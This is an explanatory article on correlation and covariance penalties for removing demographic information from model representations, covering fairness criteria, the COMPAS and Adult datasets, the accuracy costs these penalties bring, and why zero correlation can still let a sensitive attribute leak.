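# Correlation penalties that remove demographic information from learned representations, and what they cost in accuracy

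## Why remove demographic information from a model's representation?

A correlation penalty is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that a machine-learning model minimises during training. The term grows as the model's internal numbers, or its final output, become more correlated with a demographic attribute such as sex, race or age. Training with the penalty makes the model depend less on that attribute, but usually also makes it less accurate. The method is one of the simplest in fair machine learning, a field concerned with automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, job interviews, bail and diagnoses. It assumes that one can remove demographic information from a model and keep the useful information.

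A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers call the list that an intermediate layer produces a *representation*, usually written Z. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) trained a typical network on Adult, a file of US survey records from 1994. Each person enters as 114 numbers that encode education, occupation and so on. Three layers turn these into 500, then 200, then 100 numbers. The last 100 are the representation, and a final step weighs them to score how likely the person is to earn over $50,000 a year. Training determines what these numbers encode, and it keeps whatever helps with the prediction. Sex helps because 31.0% of men in these data earn over $50,000, compared with 11.3% of women. The share of a group whose true label is positive is its *base rate*.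 When base rates differ, a model trained only for accuracy gains by encoding who belongs to which group.

### Why deleting the column fails

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a bank that predicts its clients' incomes and may not legally disadvantage them by gender. The obvious first step is to delete the sex column.

Deleting the sex column from Adult achieves very little. University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* also lists a column called "relationship", whose values include "Husband" and "Wife", so a model can still tell the sex of the people with those values. If the bank deletes that column too, a network can combine the weaker clues in occupation and weekly hours. A feature that stands in for a sensitive attribute is a *proxy*. A well-known example is the American ZIP code, which *10 Years of Fair Representations*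 (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain why a model can infer ethnicity from data that does not list it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features "redundant encodings" and dismisses "fairness through unawareness" because of them.

The bank could keep deleting proxies such as occupation and hours, but these also predict income, and removing every proxy would leave little data. So the methods in this field keep the sensitive attribute, S, in the training data and use it to find and suppress its traces elsewhere. Most of them no longer need S after training.

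### Three criteria for a fair decision

To judge whether removal works, we first need to define an unfair decision, and the usual criteria do this by comparing groups. Here Y is the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and Ŷ is the model's decision, which is normally yes when a score between 0 and 1 is above a threshold.

*Demographic parity* holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

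P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap.

*Equalized odds* makes the same comparison among people with the same true label:

Equalized odds requires a classifier to make the positive prediction (Ŷ = 1) at the same rate in both demographic groups (S = 0 and S = 1) among people with the same true label Y. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

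With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of real positives that the model correctly identifies. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of real negatives that the model wrongly marks as positive. *Equal opportunity* requires equal rates across groups only for people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay.

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who went back to jail on a new charge within two years. The table illustrates the definitions with figures calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treating a medium or high score as the positive decision.

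| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new offence recorded within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate (rated medium or high risk) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

COMPAS fails all three criteria. The demographic parity gap is 24 percentage points, and both error rates differ between groups by about 20 points. A positive decision here is bad for the defendant, so equal opportunity applies to the people who were not arrested again. It requires that the score clear them equally often in each group, which means the false positive rates must match. ProPublica's main complaint was that these rates differed.

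Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, had two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, because perfect predictions reproduce the difference. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, but it assumes the labels are correct. The labels in COMPAS record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. The criteria also conflict with one another, which makes it harder to say whether removing demographic information makes decisions fairer at all.

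### Keeping Y and losing S

The idea of applying the fairness requirement to the representation instead of the decision goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). Some of the same people had earlier worked out a scheme in which a regulator maps individuals to an intermediate form and companies then build classifiers on that form. The scheme needed somebody to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it could not handle people outside the original data. The 2013 paper introduced a mapping learned from examples, which should "lose any information that can identify whether the person belongs to the protected subgroup" and keep as much of the rest as possible.

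The model is small by present standards. It places a set of prototypes, K points in the space of input features, and assigns each person to them with probabilities that fall off with distance. Those K probabilities are the representation. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y.

L_y is the error in predicting Y, and L_x is the error in reconstructing the person's original features from Z. L_z, the fairness term, is the sum over prototypes of the absolute difference between the average assignment probability in the protected group and the average in everyone else. When S has only two values, a difference in group averages is proportional to the covariance with S, so the first method of this kind already used a penalty closely related to the correlation penalty.

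Ten years later, in a talk with the same title, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) said they had first tried training one function to recover S from Z while the encoder worked against it. Alternating between the two was unstable, so they used prototypes instead. Other researchers later got this approach to work well enough to build adversarial debiasing on it.

If a representation Z has the same distribution in every demographic group, then so does anything computed from Z alone. Every score and threshold later built on it will therefore satisfy demographic parity, whatever the builder's intentions. (For equalized odds, the distributions must match among people with the same true label.) This is useful when one party holds the data and another makes the decisions. Madras (2018), presenting a later method, gave the example of a data owner who passes records to a vendor, which then shows disadvantaged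 groups advertisements for worse lines of credit. The owner cannot inspect everything the vendor does, but can release only Z. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to limit the personal data that machine learning uses, treats matching distributions as a privacy protection, since whoever receives Z should be unable to infer the demographic attribute.

Zemel and colleagues tested this reuse on Adult. They removed age from the inputs, learned a representation Z with income as Y and gender as S, and then trained a new linear predictor on Z to predict age. Compared with a predictor using the raw features, it lost less than 7% in accuracy, and the gap between men and women in its positive predictions shrank by more than 97%. This was a single transfer task with a simple predictor, so it shows that reuse is possible but not that Z is safe against every possible predictor.

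### Penalising the representation or the score

A designer can penalize either the final score or the representation. A penalty on the score constrains only one decision. The 100 numbers in Zhao and Gordon's last layer may still encode sex even when the final weighting cancels it out, and a second classifier trained on those numbers can reintroduce it. A penalty on the representation aims to remove the information before any decision is made, so that it also covers unanticipated uses. This is more demanding because a score is a single number, while a representation may have hundreds of dimensions that could encode S.

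Whether to remove demographic information from the representation Z depends on who will use it. Cerrato and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on fair representations and concluded that their one unique advantage is that they let a trusted regulator and a data user divide the labour. If one bank both trains the model and makes the loan decisions, constraining the decisions directly is easier to explain and often sufficient. The bank could also adjust the decision threshold for each group after training, but it would then need to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

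### Checking what is left

Researchers can't tell whether Z still contains S by looking at it, so they freeze the trained model and train a new classifier, a *probe*, to predict S from Z. Zemel and colleagues did this in 2013 and found that their probe was significantly less accurate than one using the raw features, and closer to the 0.5 they took as random guessing. They acknowledged that the result was specific to their way of predicting S. That caveat is still under dispute, and in *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object that when a method defines removal as the failure of a chosen probe or adversary, its goal depends on that choice.

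Accuracy can also be misleading for a probe. In Adult, 67.3% of the people are men, so a probe that always answers "man" is right that often without having learned anything. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than a randomly chosen man. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 means the probe ranks every woman above every man, and group sizes do not affect the measure. The AUROC can also be used to evaluate predictions of Y. ProPublica reports a closely related ranking measure of 63.6% for COMPAS, and quotes the score's maker as calling 0.70 or above satisfactory.

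### The datasets that recur

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles and found that 118 used the Adult dataset and 81 used COMPAS. Much of what the field believes about how much accuracy models lose when they are made fairer therefore comes from these two datasets, and both have defects.

In COMPAS, the problem is the labels. ProPublica's version records arrests instead of offences, and it contains a processing error that inflates the overall rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the corrected rate at 36.2%, compared with the published 45.1%. The same error makes the base rates in the table above too high but hardly changes the false positive and true positive rates.

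CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays with labels for findings such as pneumonia. It is an example of a different kind of problem, in which the input is an image and has no sex or race column to delete. Fairness researchers working with medical data mostly aim for similar diagnostic performance across patient groups, and seldom for equal rates of positive diagnosis.

The Adult dataset has 48,842 people and 14 features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the full dataset, 76.07% of people earn $50,000 or less, or 75.22% if rows with missing values are dropped, as many researchers do. A model that always predicts "no" is therefore right about 75% of the time. It also meets all three fairness criteria exactly, because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

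*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy on this dataset, so a good model improves on that figure by about ten points. A penalised model that drops to 80% loses about half of that improvement.

Ding and colleagues also found that $50,000 was a poor choice of threshold. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, but at the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women. Nearly everyone in those groups therefore has the same label, and a model can score well on them by always predicting an income below the threshold. When they lowered the threshold to around $25,000, fairness methods lost significantly more accuracy. They built replacement tasks from newer census surveys, including an income task on which always guessing the more common label is only 63.1% accurate and logistic regression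 is 77.1% accurate.

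## How is a correlation penalty computed?

Training with a correlation penalty minimises the sum of two quantities:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · penalty.

The prediction loss is the model's average error on Y over the training examples. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much the prediction loss may rise in exchange for a given fall in the penalty, and λ = 0 gives the *unpenalised model*. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) uses this form for fairness methods that act during training, which differ mainly in their choice of penalty.

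Covariance is the simplest choice. It is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own means. For one coordinate Z_j of the representation,

Cov(Z_j, S) = E[(Z_j − E[Z_j]) · (S − E[S])],

where E stands for the average over people. The result is positive if people with S = 1 tend to have above-average values of Z_j, and negative if they tend to have below-average ones. Positive and negative covariances would cancel in a plain sum, so the *covariance penalty* squares them first:

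R_cov = Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S)².

The *correlation penalty* also divides each term by the two variances:

R_corr = Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S)² / (Var(Z_j) · Var(S)).

Each term is now a squared Pearson correlation, which lies between 0 and 1.

Published versions vary in small ways that affect λ. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026), which trains a network to recommend one of several treatments to each person, averages the squared covariances over the output coordinates instead of adding them up. With 100 coordinates, the same λ would weight the penalty 100 times as heavily with a sum as with an average. Others take absolute values instead of squares, as Beutel and colleagues at Google did in 2019 with a correlation. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the covariance, so some covariance usually remains at any finite λ, whereas the gradient of an absolute value stays the same size until the covariance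 reaches zero. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) classes all such penalties as linear measures, which do not ensure that predictions are fully independent of S.

### A penalty on the gap between group means

When S has only two values, the covariance has a simple meaning. Let p be the share of people with S = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average of Z_j in the two groups. The product Z_j·S is zero for everyone with S = 0, so its average is pμ₁. The overall average of Z_j is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the average of S is p. Therefore

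Cov(Z_j, S) = pμ₁ − p·(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the groups' means, where p is one group's share of the population. For a fixed population p(1 − p) is constant, so penalizing the covariance penalizes the gap. Chen and colleagues use this identity to justify their penalty.

The identity also applies to yes-or-no decisions, whose mean in a group is the group's selection rate. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) proves that the demographic parity gap for such decisions equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), where Var(S) is p(1 − p). In the COMPAS data, 60% of the defendants in the earlier table are Black, so Var(S) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The selection rates also differ by 0.24, so the covariance between the rating and race is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.058. Gradient-based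 training cannot use this quantity directly, because a decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Designers penalise the scores instead, using the gap in mean scores as a proxy for the gap in decisions.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the penalty weak for small groups. Adult has 14,695 women among its 45,222 people with no missing values, so p(1 − p) = 0.219. The Bank dataset, another common benchmark, records whether 41,188 bank clients subscribed to a term deposit. Only 1,978 of them are under 25 or over 60, so p(1 − p) = 0.046. The same gap in means produces a squared covariance 23 times smaller in Bank than in Adult, and λ would have to be 23 times larger to compensate. Dividing by Var(S), as the correlation does, removes only part of this difference.

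Penalising |μ₁ − μ₀| itself avoids the factor. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists this as the demographic parity penalty. Wang and colleagues analyse a similar penalty, which they trace to Madras and colleagues. It sums the scores in each group, divides both sums by the size of the whole dataset, and takes the absolute difference. The result is |pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀|, which is zero at equal means only if the groups are the same size. Wang and colleagues also state that, with two groups, the covariance has half the influence of this penalty on a model. The factor of one half also requires equal groups, and they balanced the groups in their Adult experiment.

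### An example with eight people

Suppose a model gives these scores to two groups of four:

| | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (S = 1) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Group 0 (S = 0) | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 |

Half the people are in group 1, so p(1 − p) = 0.25, and the gap in means is 0.2. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The scores have a variance of 0.03, so their standard deviation is about 0.173. The standard deviation of S is 0.5. The correlation is 0.05 / (0.173 × 0.5), or about 0.58.

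The squared correlation, R², is one third, which means group membership explains a third of the variance in scores. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, limit R² directly when the outcome is a continuous number. For yes-or-no outcomes, they add a penalty based on centred correlations to logistic regression. Their method is meant for cases where S is not recorded, so it first estimates S from other features.

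If every score is multiplied by 0.1, the gap in means falls to 0.02 and the covariance to 0.005. The standard deviation of the scores also falls tenfold, so the correlation is still 0.58. A squared covariance penalty falls a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.000025, even though the ranking of the eight people and the overlap between the groups have not changed.

A covariance penalty depends on the scale of Z, which matters most when the penalty acts on a hidden layer. Training can divide Z by ten and multiply the weights of the next layer by ten. Every prediction stays the same and a probe can recover S as well as before, but the penalty almost disappears. Something else in the training must therefore fix the scale of Z, such as a normalisation step or a penalty on large weights. In *FairITR*, the network recommends the treatment with the highest score, so shrinking all the outputs together would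 change no recommendation. Only the treatment loss discourages this shrinking, because it is lower when the best option wins by a wide margin.

The correlation is undefined when a model gives every person the same score, for example by always predicting "no", because the variance is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Programmers therefore add a small constant to the denominator. The penalty's gradient also grows as the spread of Z shrinks, so a nearly constant coordinate can receive very large updates.

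Training can also lower a correlation by spreading out the values within each group, even if the gap between the group means stays the same. If the eight numbers were coordinates of Z, which can exceed 1, doubling each one's distance from its group mean would leave the covariance at 0.05 and cut the correlation from 0.58 to 0.33. Unlike the rescaling, this makes the groups overlap more, so some information about S is lost.

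### Decision boundary covariance

The best-known early version of the idea is a constraint on linear classifiers, which Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Constraints* (2015) and published in a fuller version in 2017. They started from American discrimination law, particularly the "80% rule" for hiring, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

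Building this rule into training is hard. A selection rate changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary, so small changes to the model usually have no effect on it, and the resulting optimisation problem is not convex (a convex problem has no local optima in which a solver can get stuck). Zafar and colleagues replaced the decision with the signed distance from the boundary, which is positive on the "yes" side and negative on the "no" side. For a linear classifier with weights θ they measured this as θᵀx, the weighted sum of a person's features. Their logistic regression minimises its usual loss subject to

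−c ≤ (1/N) · Σ_i (S_i − S̄) · θᵀx_i ≤ c,

where N is the number of people and S̄ is the average of S. The middle expression is the covariance between S and the distance. It is linear in θ, so the problem stays convex. The same constraint works for support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes.

Because the problem is convex, the solution for each threshold c has the lowest loss that any weights can reach without exceeding c. Each c also corresponds to some λ in the penalty form, so constraining the covariance gives the same solutions as penalizing its absolute value. For an attribute with several values, such as race, there is one constraint per group, and a designer can add more for combinations such as Black women.

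The threshold c cannot be converted into a percentage under the 80% rule. Zafar and colleagues found that a lower covariance went with a higher ratio of selection rates, but they could not derive the relationship, which depends on the classifier and the data. They set c by measuring the covariance of the unconstrained classifier and multiplying it by factors from 1 down to 0.

They also turned the problem around. The reverse formulation minimises the absolute covariance subject to

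L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) · L(θ*),

where θ* are the unconstrained weights and γ is the extra loss that the designer will tolerate. It suits an employer who can defend a practice as a business necessity but must then discriminate as little as the required performance allows. They describe γ = 0 as the most fairness available at no cost. For a logistic regression with a single best solution, though, γ = 0 simply returns that solution. A stricter variant sets a limit for each individual, which can guarantee that nobody whom the original classifier accepted is now rejected.

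### What the first experiments found

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) give the fullest results in *Fairness Constraints*, the journal version of the work. For one test, they generated 4,000 artificial people with two features each and made S depend on those features so that an accurate classifier would favour one group. They controlled how closely S followed the true label, then tightened c in two steps.

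| Link between S and the label | Constraint | Accuracy | Selection rates (S = 0, S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | none | 0.87 | 0.33, 0.74 |
| Weaker | moderate | 0.82 | 0.44, 0.62 |
| Weaker | tight | 0.74 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Stronger | none | 0.87 | 0.21, 0.87 |
| Stronger | moderate | 0.71 | 0.38, 0.62 |
| Stronger | tight | 0.60 | 0.47, 0.46 |

The two unconstrained classifiers were equally accurate. Making selection rates nearly equal lowered accuracy by 13 points with the weaker link and by 27 points with the stronger one, leaving the second classifier only 10 points better than a coin toss.

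The accuracy loss was smaller on real data. On Adult, an unconstrained logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 31%, while the rule requires 80%. A constrained version that could use sex as an input was 83.9% accurate and cut the gap from 18 points to 9. The constraint therefore halved the gap and lost about 7% of the model's accuracy advantage over always predicting "no".

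A simpler method, choosing a separate decision threshold for each sex, did slightly better, giving 84.0% with a gap of 7 points or 82.8% with a gap of 1 point. Its drawback, as much legal as technical, is that it must treat applicants differently by sex when deciding.

The experiments also showed that a classifier can equalize the groups' rates in an unwelcome way, by only withdrawing positive predictions. On Adult, the constrained models moved some men to "no" and some women to "yes". On Bank, they only withdrew positive predictions from the younger and older clients, the group with the higher rate, because that reduced accuracy less. The 2015 version also tended to withdraw positive predictions on Adult, and Zafar and colleagues countered this by giving errors on high earners double weight.

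All these models were linear or close to it. A covariance of zero did not guarantee equal rates, so Zafar and colleagues call their measure a proxy. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) later traced much of this mismatch to people far from the decision boundary.

### Comparing people with the same true label

So far the penalty has compared whole groups, which aims at demographic parity. To aim at equalized odds instead, a designer computes the covariance separately among people with each true label:

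R = Σ_y Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S | Y = y)².

The mean-gap identity also holds among people who share a label, with p as the share of them in group 1. Keeping only the penalty term for Y = 1 targets equal true positive rates, and keeping only the term for Y = 0 targets equal false positive rates. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) adapts the linear penalty to equal opportunity by restricting it to people with a positive label.

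Suppose that, of the eight people above, the true positives are the people in group 1 who scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the one in group 0 who scored 0.7. The group means are then 0.77 and 0.70 among positives, and 0.50 and 0.43 among negatives. The gap is about 0.07 within each label, compared with 0.2 overall, and the covariance within each label is 0.0125, compared with 0.05 overall. If training gave every positive a score of 0.75 and every negative 0.45, the label-conditional penalty would be zero. The groups' overall means would still differ by 0.15, because 75% of group 1 and only 25% of group 0 are positive. The ordinary penalty would still penalize this difference, which the label-conditional penalty permits.

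In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) built a version for error rates, and called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". It uses a person's distance from the decision boundary only if they are on the wrong side of it, and uses zero for everyone else. This comes closer to measuring the actual errors, but it depends on how far wrong they are as well as how many there are. The optimization problem is also no longer convex, so the solver is a heuristic that may not find the best solution.

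The original covariance for false positives averaged over everyone, including people whose true label was positive. The 2019 version averages only over true negatives, because base rates can differ between groups. If 15% of all Black defendants and 15% of all white defendants in the COMPAS table were false positives, the original covariance could be zero. But 48.6% of the Black defendants and 60.6% of the white defendants had no new offence on record, so their false positive rates would be 31% and 25%.

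The 2019 paper tested the corrected constraint on COMPAS and on records of police stops in New York in 2012. In the police data, a positive label means officers found no weapon. Each gap in the table is the rate for Black people minus the rate for white people. The constrained models target both error rates at once.

| Data and method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
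| COMPAS, unconstrained | 0.664 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| COMPAS, covariance constraint, race as an input | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| COMPAS, separate thresholds by race | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Police stops, unconstrained | 0.751 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Police stops, covariance constraint, race as an input | 0.726 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Police stops, covariance constraint, race not an input | 0.642 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
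| Police stops, separate thresholds by race | 0.722 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The constraint lowered accuracy by one point on COMPAS. On the police data, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points if the classifier could use race and by 11 if it could not, so forbidding the use of race at decision time can reduce accuracy far more than the fairness target itself does.

These cases were favourable because each group had the higher rate of one kind of error, so moving the boundary to fix one also fixed the other. In artificial data where one group had more errors of both kinds, Zafar and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 0.81 to 0.58 when they constrained both. The resulting classifier had false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.85, so it made the rates nearly equal by accepting almost everyone.

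### One training step

A neural network trains on small batches of examples and estimates the penalty afresh from each one. This is one step with a correlation penalty on Z:

```
input: a batch of n people with features x, labels y, attribute s (0 or 1)
       penalty weight lam, small constant eps

Z     = encoder(x)                      # n rows, one column per coordinate
score = output_layer(Z)
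pred  = mean(loss(score, y))

Zc  = Z - column_means(Z)               # centre each coordinate
sc  = s - mean(s)                       # centre the attribute
cov = transpose(Zc) @ sc / n            # one covariance per coordinate
var = column_means(Zc * Zc)
pen = sum(cov^2 / (var * mean(sc * sc) + eps))

total = pred + lam * pen
update encoder and output_layer with one gradient step on total
```

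For the covariance penalty, the last line of the penalty block becomes `pen = sum(cov^2)`. The label-conditional version runs the block separately on the rows with y = 1 and the rows with y = 0, then adds the two results. Chen and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects a small bias in the sample covariance.

In the covariance version, the gradient of the penalty with respect to one person's value is 2 · Cov · (s_i − s̄) / n. Its size is 0.00625 for each of the eight people, so a gradient step on the penalty lowers every score in group 1 and raises every score in group 0 by the same amount, whatever the person's true label or current score. The prediction loss counteracts this most where the model has evidence about Y, so the scores that end up moving most are those that were based on little besides group membership.

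The penalty needs no second network and adds almost no computation, but its weight λ has to be found by trial. *FairITR*, which also trains an adversary, used cross-validation to set covariance weights of 10, 2 and 20 on three datasets. In one dataset, from a marketing campaign that sent customers one of two emails or none, the disparity in recommendations between the two customer groups fell below 0.05 at a weight of 2 and to about 0.02 at a weight of 10. The loss in customer response was mild up to a weight of 2 and steeper beyond it.

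If a batch contains only one group, the centred attribute is zero for every example, so the penalty is zero for that step whatever Z contains. Small batches make the estimate noisy even when both groups are present, especially in the label-conditional version, which splits each batch again by Y.

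## What does zero correlation guarantee, and what can still leak?

If the penalty drives the covariance between S and every coordinate of Z to zero, no linear probe, which predicts S from a weighted sum of the coordinates, can do better than a constant guess. This property is known as *linear guardedness*. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved this result in *LEACE*, and also proved the converse, that if even one coordinate has nonzero covariance with S, some linear probe beats the constant guess.

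### The theorem and its proof

A linear predictor computes b + w·Z, a constant plus a weighted sum of Z's coordinates. Z linearly guards S if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downward, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a logistic regression.

The proof from zero covariance to guardedness takes three steps.

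1. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between group means, so if every covariance is zero, both groups have the same mean in every coordinate.
2. The average output of a linear predictor in a group is b + w·(the group's mean). That is the same number in both groups. Call it c.
3. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average output (Jensen's inequality). The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess of c, and so no better than the best constant.

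The converse needs only one loss, cross-entropy. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability p of belonging to group 1. Now move the weight on Z_j slightly away from zero. The slope of the average loss at that point is

E[(p − S) · Z_j] = −Cov(Z_j, S).

If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant.

The penalty can treat each coordinate separately because a weighted sum of coordinates that all have zero covariance with S also has zero covariance with S. Any linear score later built on Z will therefore have the same average in both groups. Belrose and colleagues call this "statistical parity", a term that usually means demographic parity. Equal average scores are a weaker property, because selection rates can still differ widely.

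### Small correlations add up

The theorem requires a covariance of exactly zero, but a squared penalty at a finite λ usually leaves a little. Suppose Z has 100 coordinates and the two groups are the same size. Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one group's mean is 0.2 higher in every coordinate. Each coordinate's correlation with S is only about 0.10. But if a probe adds up all 100 coordinates, the group means of the sum differ by 20, while its standard deviation within each group is 10. A cutoff halfway between the means then identifies the group correctly 84% of the time.

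Zero correlation on the training data also doesn't guarantee zero correlation on new people. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if someone removes all covariance with the demographic label on a dataset, a logistic regression fitted to optimality on that dataset returns a constant score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The theorem guarantees this result, so it is not evidence about anyone outside the dataset. The probe has to be tested on people whose data were not used to fit the probe or apply the penalty.

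The guarantee is also limited to convex losses, which excludes accuracy. Suppose three quarters of group 1 have Z = −1 and the other quarter have Z = 3, while everyone in group 0 has Z = 0. Both means are zero, so the covariance is zero and a logistic regression predicting group from Z gives Z zero weight. But the rule "a negative value means group 1" is right for three quarters of group 1 and all of group 0, or 87.5% of people if the groups are the same size. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC. In this example, ranking people by −Z gives an AUROC of 0.75.

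### Information that a mean does not show

Nonlinear probes can do better still. The standard example takes two lines:

- in group 1, Z is −1 or +1, each half the time;
- in group 0, Z is always 0.

Suppose a representation Z is always 0 in group 0, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability in group 1. Z has a mean of zero in both groups, so its covariance with group membership is zero. But Z² is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1, so it identifies the group perfectly.

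A neural network can easily compute the absolute value of Z. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), and two of these give max(0, Z) + max(0, −Z), which equals |Z|. If the penalty acts on a middle layer, the next layer can therefore recover the group in full. If only the final weighted sum follows the penalised layer, the score has the same mean in both groups, but in this example a threshold of 0.5 still accepts half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

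A final layer that chooses among several classes can leak more about the group than one that answers yes or no. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with two coordinates. One group's members lie in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, and the other group's lie in the other two. The clusters are placed symmetrically, so both group means are at the centre and no linear probe can recover the group. A linear classifier is then trained with four classes, one for each quadrant. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates and, taken alone, has zero covariance with the group. But the classifier picks the class with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step, and the chosen class reveals the quadrant and therefore the group.

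Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, with only two classes, a linear classifier's decisions cannot leak the attribute if Z is already guarded against linear rules that give a hard yes-or-no guess about the group. Zero covariance does not ensure this, as the 87.5% rule above shows. Their multiclass result proves only that a classifier that leaks can exist, so it leaves open how often training on real labels would produce one.

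It is also unclear how often ordinary training encodes S nonlinearly, a question Belrose and colleagues left open. They conjectured that editing a representation to defeat every nonlinear probe, while keeping its useful content, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that in the worst case Z could contain S in encrypted form. Designers who want more than linear protection can penalise measures that also detect nonlinear dependence, which the next section covers.

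### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

Take the eight people from the earlier example and lower every score in group 1 by 0.2. Group 1 now has 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and group 0 still has 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, so the covariance is zero. The share of each group that gets a positive decision depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Group 1 accepted | Group 0 accepted |
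|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.55, the model accepts half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0. At 0.35, it accepts a larger share of group 0 than of group 1. The covariance is zero in every row because moving the threshold is the same as adding a constant to every score, which doesn't change the covariance.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that the decision boundary covariance of Zafar and colleagues has this weakness, as does a close variant from another team. For a linear classifier, neither constraint depends on the intercept, the constant that sets where the boundary lies. Lohaus and colleagues illustrated this with artificial two-dimensional data by sliding a constrained classifier's boundary sideways, which changed the gap in decisions between groups but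 not the constraint's value.

Among the eight people, group 1 originally scored about 0.07 higher than group 0 within each true label. Subtracting 0.2 from group 1's scores leaves them about 0.13 lower within each label, even though the overall averages now match. The averages match only because group 1 contains more people whose true label is positive.

He and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose Z has zero covariance with S among the positives and also among the negatives. Each group's mean then depends only on its share of positives, so the overall gap in means is

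(difference in base rates) × (mean of Z among positives − mean of Z among negatives).

The ordinary penalty and the label-conditional penalty can both reach zero only if the base rates are equal across groups or if positives and negatives have the same mean in Z. In the second case, no linear predictor can recover Y from Z.

He and colleagues also measured the leak on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "young". They chose 85 pairs of labels, with one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. They edited representations of the photographs from four general-purpose image models so that the attribute had no covariance with any coordinate on the data used for the edit. In all four models, a probe could still recover the attribute among people with the same task label. The more strongly the two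 labels were associated, the more a check of the whole population differed from a check within each task label.

A second test used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After the edit, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe for the tube did worse overall than a guess from the diagnosis alone.

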